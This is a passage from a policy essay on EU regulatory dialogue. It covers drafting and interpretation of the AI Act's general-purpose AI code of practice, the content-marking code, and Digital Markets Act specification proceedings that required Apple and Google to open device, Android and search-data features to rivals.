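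Changes to the text that favour industry are stronger evidence, and the loss of the indicators is probably one. But drafts are a poor baseline, because drafters who expect opposition may start by asking for more than they want, and a first draft may contain requirements that nobody could carry out. If a company explains that a test is technically impossible and the chairs delete it, the change favours the company, but the chairs made it because they learned something.

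Not every provision moved in the companies' favour. Meta and xAI rejected all or part of the final text, while organisations of authors and other rights holders complained that the code and its accompanying documents did too little to protect their works. Complaints from both sides do not show that the text was balanced, because both sides could also object to a text captured by industry if the companies had asked for even more.

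The strongest evidence would be a text that departed from the law's purpose. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act made roughly this accusation, objecting that the third draft let companies choose whether to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, so a code that let companies ignore them would have departed from the law, whoever had asked for it.

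The final code partly reversed this change. Signatories must always address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. When they look for other risks, they must also consider those to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, but each company makes the first judgement about whether such a risk is systemic. When the code appeared, leading members of the Parliament said that it kept core protections despite intense lobbying.

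On this record, the complaint about access is well founded, but capture is unproven. The treatment of fundamental rights comes closest to supporting the charge of capture. Georgosouli's test of public standards rightly compares the code with the Act rather than with earlier drafts. That comparison is difficult because the Act is meant to support innovation as well as to provide a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company can invoke innovation against almost any burden.

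### Who settles what the code means

A code that looks well drafted can still become less effective in use. If a signatory and the AI Office disagree about whether an evaluation was good enough, the thirteen people who wrote the code are badly placed to help. Their role ended with the final text, and they signed declarations that forbid them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. The AI Office therefore controls much of the best evidence of what a measure was meant to achieve.

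Black studied a related problem in 2017, looking at three cross-border standard-setters. These bodies had no formal legal base, so their authority to interpret their own norms depended on whether others accepted it as legitimate. She argued that such regulators work to create and maintain their legitimacy, and that it depends partly on how effective they are.

The Commission is in a much stronger position. It alone supervises general-purpose models under the Act, and it can demand information, evaluate a model and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce* (2026) noted that the duties had applied since August 2025 and that enforcement would follow a year later. When the Commission sets a fine, it can consider that a company kept its commitments under the code.

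Yet the code itself is voluntary, so the Commission shares some of the difficulties of Black's standard-setters. A signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, but each company decides whether to sign the new version. If the AI Office reads the measures much more strictly than the companies expected, some may leave and risk relying on "alternative adequate means" instead. The threat of extra scrutiny will deter them only if the AI Office has the staff to carry it out.

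xAI's partial signature shows how the Commission uses its authority in practice. The Act says that providers of ordinary models may limit themselves to the parts of a code that concern Article 53. It doesn't say whether a company may sign the safety chapter and skip the rest. The Commission answered the question in its guidance by stating that a company which opts out of a chapter simply loses the benefit of that chapter. No court is likely to review this answer soon, because the companies that benefit from it have no reason to sue.

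In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act. Until then, the AI Office and the Board had assessed codes together, and the Commission could approve a code by a formal act that gave it "general validity" across the EU. Such an act might have made the code the only way to comply. The amendment abolished this option on the ground that codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity. Companies outside the code are safer as a result. The amendment also gave the assessment to the Commission. The member states, which sit on the Board, now advise on codes instead of jointly assessing them, though the Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

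The amended Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, although the procedure for approving one no longer exists. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the amending law, indicates that providers may rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate. The amending law was meant to simplify the rules, but it leaves officials to interpret the word "approved".

The same law gave the AI Office new powers over certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own model. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before ordering changes, and it can make the company's proposals binding. It must publish those decisions but need not publish the conversations that led to them. These provisions cover finished systems, such as chatbots, and do not change the rules on the underlying model.

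Much of the continuing interpretation of the code takes place in the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. It is meant to help companies apply the code consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about the real-world use of models could supplement tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information could reveal harms that develop slowly, like the flattery in the invented case.

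The meeting also covered web crawling and how rights holders can refuse it. The arrangement is more troubling here because only model providers can sign the code, and an understanding reached in the taskforce could become the accepted meaning of "comply" before rights holders hear of it. Rights holders can still go to court under copyright law, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over what the Act means. But a case can take years, and by then most companies will have built their crawlers around the taskforce's understanding.

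### The code on marking AI-generated content

In late 2025 the Commission began work on a second code, under Article 50 of the Act, using a similar process with independent chairs and working groups. Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output so that others can detect that AI made it, and requires people who use AI to make deep fakes to disclose that they did so. According to the Commission, participants at an early workshop debated exceptions for content that deceives nobody, the varying degrees of AI involvement in a work, and the danger that people will stop noticing labels if they see too many.

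The duties in Article 50 fall on a much wider group than the developers of large models, including broadcasters and advertising agencies that publish deep fakes. The Commission's argument for giving the code's addressees special access would therefore apply to many more people, but still not to the viewers whom the labels are supposed to protect. The Commission published minutes and a participant list for the early working group meetings, so people who weren't there could at least see who took part.

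The amended Act gave systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to meet the marking duty. It also applies the new assessment procedure to this code. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it may write common rules itself, but this requires a formal act and a vote by a committee of member states.

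## Compliance talks under the Digital Markets Act

The European Union adopted the Digital Markets Act in 2022 to make digital markets fairer and easier for competitors to enter. The Commission has designated Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers because other businesses depend on their services to reach customers. Unlike companies that sign an AI code of practice, which can withdraw from it, these seven large platform companies cannot opt out of the Act.

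The Act affects AI because AI services need access to operating systems, data and users, much of which gatekeepers control. About 60 per cent of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone, and Google gives its own assistant, Gemini, deep access to Android. A rival assistant that users cannot wake by voice, or that cannot act inside other apps, is a worse product however good its model is. The Act is not an AI safety law, and it does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

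The European Commission's first review of the Act, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), calls "constant regulatory dialogue" with gatekeepers and third parties the primary method of enforcement. The phrase resembles Black's "regulatory conversations", but the review doesn't cite her, and applying her work to the Act is again an extension of that work.

### From talk to command

The Act's duties bind a gatekeeper directly, starting six months after its designation. They took effect for Apple's iOS and App Store, and for Google's designated services, on 7 March 2024. Each gatekeeper must publish a yearly report on how it complies, and it presents the report at a public workshop where other companies can ask questions. Throughout the year, Commission officials also meet gatekeepers and the businesses that depend on them.

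If these exchanges leave a complex duty unclear, the Commission can open specification proceedings under Article 8, on its own initiative or at the gatekeeper's request. It must send the gatekeeper preliminary findings within three months. It must also publish a summary of the case and the measures it is considering, so that third parties can comment. It then consults a committee of member states and should adopt a decision within six months of opening the case. The decision is binding, but it doesn't assess whether the gatekeeper has broken the law or impose a fine.

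To punish a gatekeeper, the Commission must open separate non-compliance proceedings, in which it can fine the gatekeeper and order it to end the breach. The fine can reach 10 per cent of the company's global turnover, according to The News International's *Apple loses legal challenge against EU Big Tech rules* (2026). A gatekeeper can challenge either kind of decision in the EU's General Court, and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice.

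Separating specification from punishment eases Black's enforcement paradox, because a gatekeeper can learn what a duty requires without being penalized for misreading it. The European Commission stresses the help that specification offers. In *Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025), it announced its first two specification decisions and described itself as "assisting Apple", although Apple had to obey both.

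### What "effective interoperability" came to mean for Apple

Those decisions concerned Article 6(7) of the Act, which requires Apple to give other companies, free of charge, "effective interoperability" with the iOS features that Apple's own products use, so that a rival's watch or headphones can work with an iPhone. Apple may restrict access to protect the integrity of its system, but only with "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures that it can justify. People can accept this wording and still disagree about whether a rival's watch must pair with an iPhone as easily as an Apple Watch does.

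According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025), only Apple Watch owners could at the time receive iPhone notifications with images or choose how to reply, and only Apple's headphones could switch automatically between devices. The Commission opened proceedings on 19 September 2024 and published draft measures on 18 December. It received 63 responses from businesses, users and others, and passed them all to Apple, which replied to the preliminary findings in January 2025.

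Apple argues more broadly that the duty endangers its users and takes its property. MacRumors' *Apple Hits Back at EU Law in Court* (2025) reported that at an October 2025 hearing, in a separate lawsuit about its designation, Apple complained of "hugely onerous and intrusive burdens" and said the Act conflicted with protections for security, privacy and property. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that joined that lawsuit on the Commission's side, replied in its *Legal Corner* (2026) that Apple should compete on trustworthiness instead of locking users in. But ACT, a trade association for app companies, warned that the Commission's reading of Article 6(7) would open private information to "anyone, including bad actors".

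The first decision covered nine features for connected devices and treated "effective" access as parity with Apple. Apple must give other companies' devices access as effective as its own devices have, without extra steps for the user, and must share any new function of these features once its own products have it.

The second decision regulates how Apple handles developers' requests for access to other features. According to the European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings*, Apple has 20 working days to decide whether a request is eligible, 40 to send a project plan, and at most 24 months to release a solution. A developer whose request Apple rejects can appeal to a review board inside Apple and then ask for an independent conciliator, whose recommendation is binding only if both sides accept it. The decision supplies some of Black's "rules of engagement" for talks between a gatekeeper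 and the developers who depend on it.

There is some evidence that access has improved, such as third-party apps now being able to sound an alarm when an iPhone is switched off. But ARTICLE 19 (2025), a freedom of expression group, complained in October 2025 that Apple still did not provide free and effective interoperability, and in July 2026 the FSFE reported that developers still faced uncertainty, delays and refusals. Both groups campaign for stricter enforcement, and several of the deadlines for connected devices had not yet passed when ARTICLE 19 complained. However, the process decision had applied in full since July 2025, so the timetable is a weaker explanation for the delays and refusals reported in 2026.

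Apple has challenged both decisions in the General Court. According to MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025), Apple argues that the Commission exceeded its powers and breached the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. On 8 July 2026 the same court dismissed Apple's lawsuit over its designation without deciding whether the interoperability duty is lawful. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026) explains that the duty was not the legal basis of the designation, so Apple could not attack it in that case. Apple can again argue that the duty is unlawful in its challenge to the specification decisions. The judgment also left open whether Article 6(7) requires parity.

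### Google, Android and search data

On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened two specification proceedings on Google's duties, one about Android features for rival AI services and one about search data. It said these would "formalise" its existing dialogue with the company. According to Storyboard18, Google's competition counsel, Clare Kelly, replied that Android was open by design and that Google already licensed search data to competitors. She warned that wider access could harm privacy, security and innovation. The Commission published draft measures for comment in April and adopted a decision in each proceeding on 16 July.

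The Android decision covers 11 features. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes a user who wakes a rival assistant by voice and tells it to order food, which it does by using the delivery app in the background. Google must open most of the features by 1 August 2027, but it has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

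The general conditions for Google closely follow those for Apple. Access must be free, as effective as Google's own, and extended to new functions as Google's services get them. An interpretation that officials developed for watches and headphones now applies to AI assistants. This fits Black's account of how a broad term acquires a settled meaning through repeated use, although here the Commission imposed the meaning and both companies dispute it.

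The decision also leaves much to be settled in further talks. For five sensitive features, such as control of the screen, Google may admit only AI services that meet privacy and security standards. Google must consult the Commission and third parties on these standards by February 2027. Independent bodies will take part in certifying the services, but Google will write the first draft of the standards its competitors must meet.

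The search decision requires Google to share, in anonymised form, the data it collects to improve its own search engine. AI chatbots that offer search are eligible to receive it. Google was already offering data under this duty, but the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) called the offer "ineffective so far". *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that rivals will get daily records at cost-based prices, and that Google tried and failed to remove more than 90% of unique queries. Google may first check whether a recipient poses a serious security or data protection risk. Sharing is due to start in January 2027.

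Google announced on 29 September that it had appealed. It argued that Android is already open and that the search measures lack adequate safeguards, user knowledge and consent, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reported that Google also asked the court to suspend the search order. The privacy argument serves Google's interests but could still be valid. The Commission consulted privacy experts on the anonymisation method, but a court may still find the method too weak.

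### Does dialogue secure compliance or buy delay?

The duties in all these cases, and in three others that the Commission pursued as possible breaches, began to apply on 7 March 2024.

| Case | Procedure | Opened | Decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, connected devices | Specification | September 2024 | March 2025 | Last feature due June 2027 |
| Google, Android for AI | Specification | January 2026 | July 2026 | Last feature due August 2028 |
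| Google, search data | Specification | January 2026 | July 2026 | Sharing due from January 2027 |
| Apple, users' choice of browser and default apps | Non-compliance | March 2024 | April 2025 | Closed after Apple made changes |
| Apple, steering users to cheaper offers | Non-compliance | March 2024 | April 2025 | €500 million fine |
| Google, favouring its own services in search | Non-compliance | March 2024 | July 2026 | Breach found |

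The user choice case is the best evidence that dialogue can work. The Commission closed it without finding a breach and credited "a constructive dialogue" for Apple's changes. But Apple was under investigation and could have been fined, so the case supports dialogue backed by the threat of a fine rather than dialogue alone.

In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple for stopping app developers from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere and, on the same day, fined Meta €200 million in a separate case, according to Verdict. Apple sued in July, arguing that the Commission had misread the law and had no legal basis for a fine, as MLex (2025) reported. Regulation by command can also be slow. The Google Search case took 28 months to reach the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), which found that Google ranked its own shopping, flight and other services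 more favourably than those of rivals.

Specification was faster, with all three cases taking six months or less from opening to decision because the Act sets a deadline. Most of the delay came before the proceedings opened and after the decision. Google's duties had applied for more than 22 months when the Commission opened its proceedings, and the last Android feature is due almost four and a half years after the duties began. Engineering work accounts for some of that time, and AI assistants could do much less in 2024, so Google can't have withheld all these features from the start. But a specification decision sets new dates without penalizing the gatekeeper for the time already lost, so a gatekeeper whose own assistant gains users every month can benefit from long discussions even if the Commission rejects its arguments.

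The Commission, which was judging its own enforcement, found the Act "fit for purpose" in its review but acknowledged that some gatekeepers had adopted approaches that may delay or limit compliance. In *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi blamed lax enforcement and political interference by the Commission. The technology industry objected that the review ignored harm to consumers and businesses, according to Brussels Signal's *Tech industry rejects EC’s ‘unbalanced’ evaluation on Digital Markets Act* (2026). The dates partly support EDRi's complaint, since open-ended dialogue has left room for delay, although dialogue with a statutory deadline has at least produced decisions on time.

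### What limits capture, and what stays hidden

Rivals take part in specification proceedings, and they have engineers. If Apple tells officials that opening a feature would be unsafe, a headphone maker can explain how to do it safely. The charity that wanted to object in the invented case of "adequate testing" had no such expertise. Rivals' participation is probably the Act's best protection against officials who consider only the gatekeeper's view of the market. But rivals have their own interests. A chatbot company gains from Google's search data whether or not the people who typed the queries do, and those people have no comparable role in the discussion. Access to information is also unequal. Apple received all 63 responses to the draft measures, while the public received a non-confidential summary of the case.

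A specification decision binds a named company. Apple and Google cannot opt out, unlike the large developers that the AI code's drafters had to persuade. But the Commission still depends on the two companies' knowledge. The Android decision doesn't prescribe the exact technical method, and Google will report on its progress for two years, which gives it many opportunities to explain why something is more difficult than expected.

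Courts can overrule the Commission's reading of the Act, even if the gatekeeper agrees with it, provided that somebody brings a case. This comes closer to Georgosouli's public standard than anything in the code's ordinary operation, since judges can ask whether the measures serve the law's purpose. But gatekeepers have reason to sue only when the Commission demands too much. A rival could sue when it demands too little, but an informal understanding may leave nothing to challenge. In July 2026 the General Court refused to review the Commission's classification of Apple's iMessage service because the classification had no binding legal effects by itself. Rivals can also sue gatekeepers in national courts, though the Commission says such litigation is still at an early stage.

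Outsiders can see some of what changes during the talks from the published drafts. The charity FSFE complained in *DMA* (2025) that the measures on Apple's request process had become less strict about technical documentation and allowed long deadlines. As with the indicators dropped from the AI code, outsiders cannot tell from the text why officials weakened the measures, and the meetings with Apple that might explain why were private.

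Informal dialogue reveals less than formal proceedings, because it need not produce a draft or a decision. Outsiders may see that a gatekeeper has changed a product, but not what it first offered, what the Commission rejected, or which complaints officials chose not to pursue. In its review, the Commission accepted that it could tell third parties more about these talks and the changes that follow them, but it did not commit to publishing minutes.
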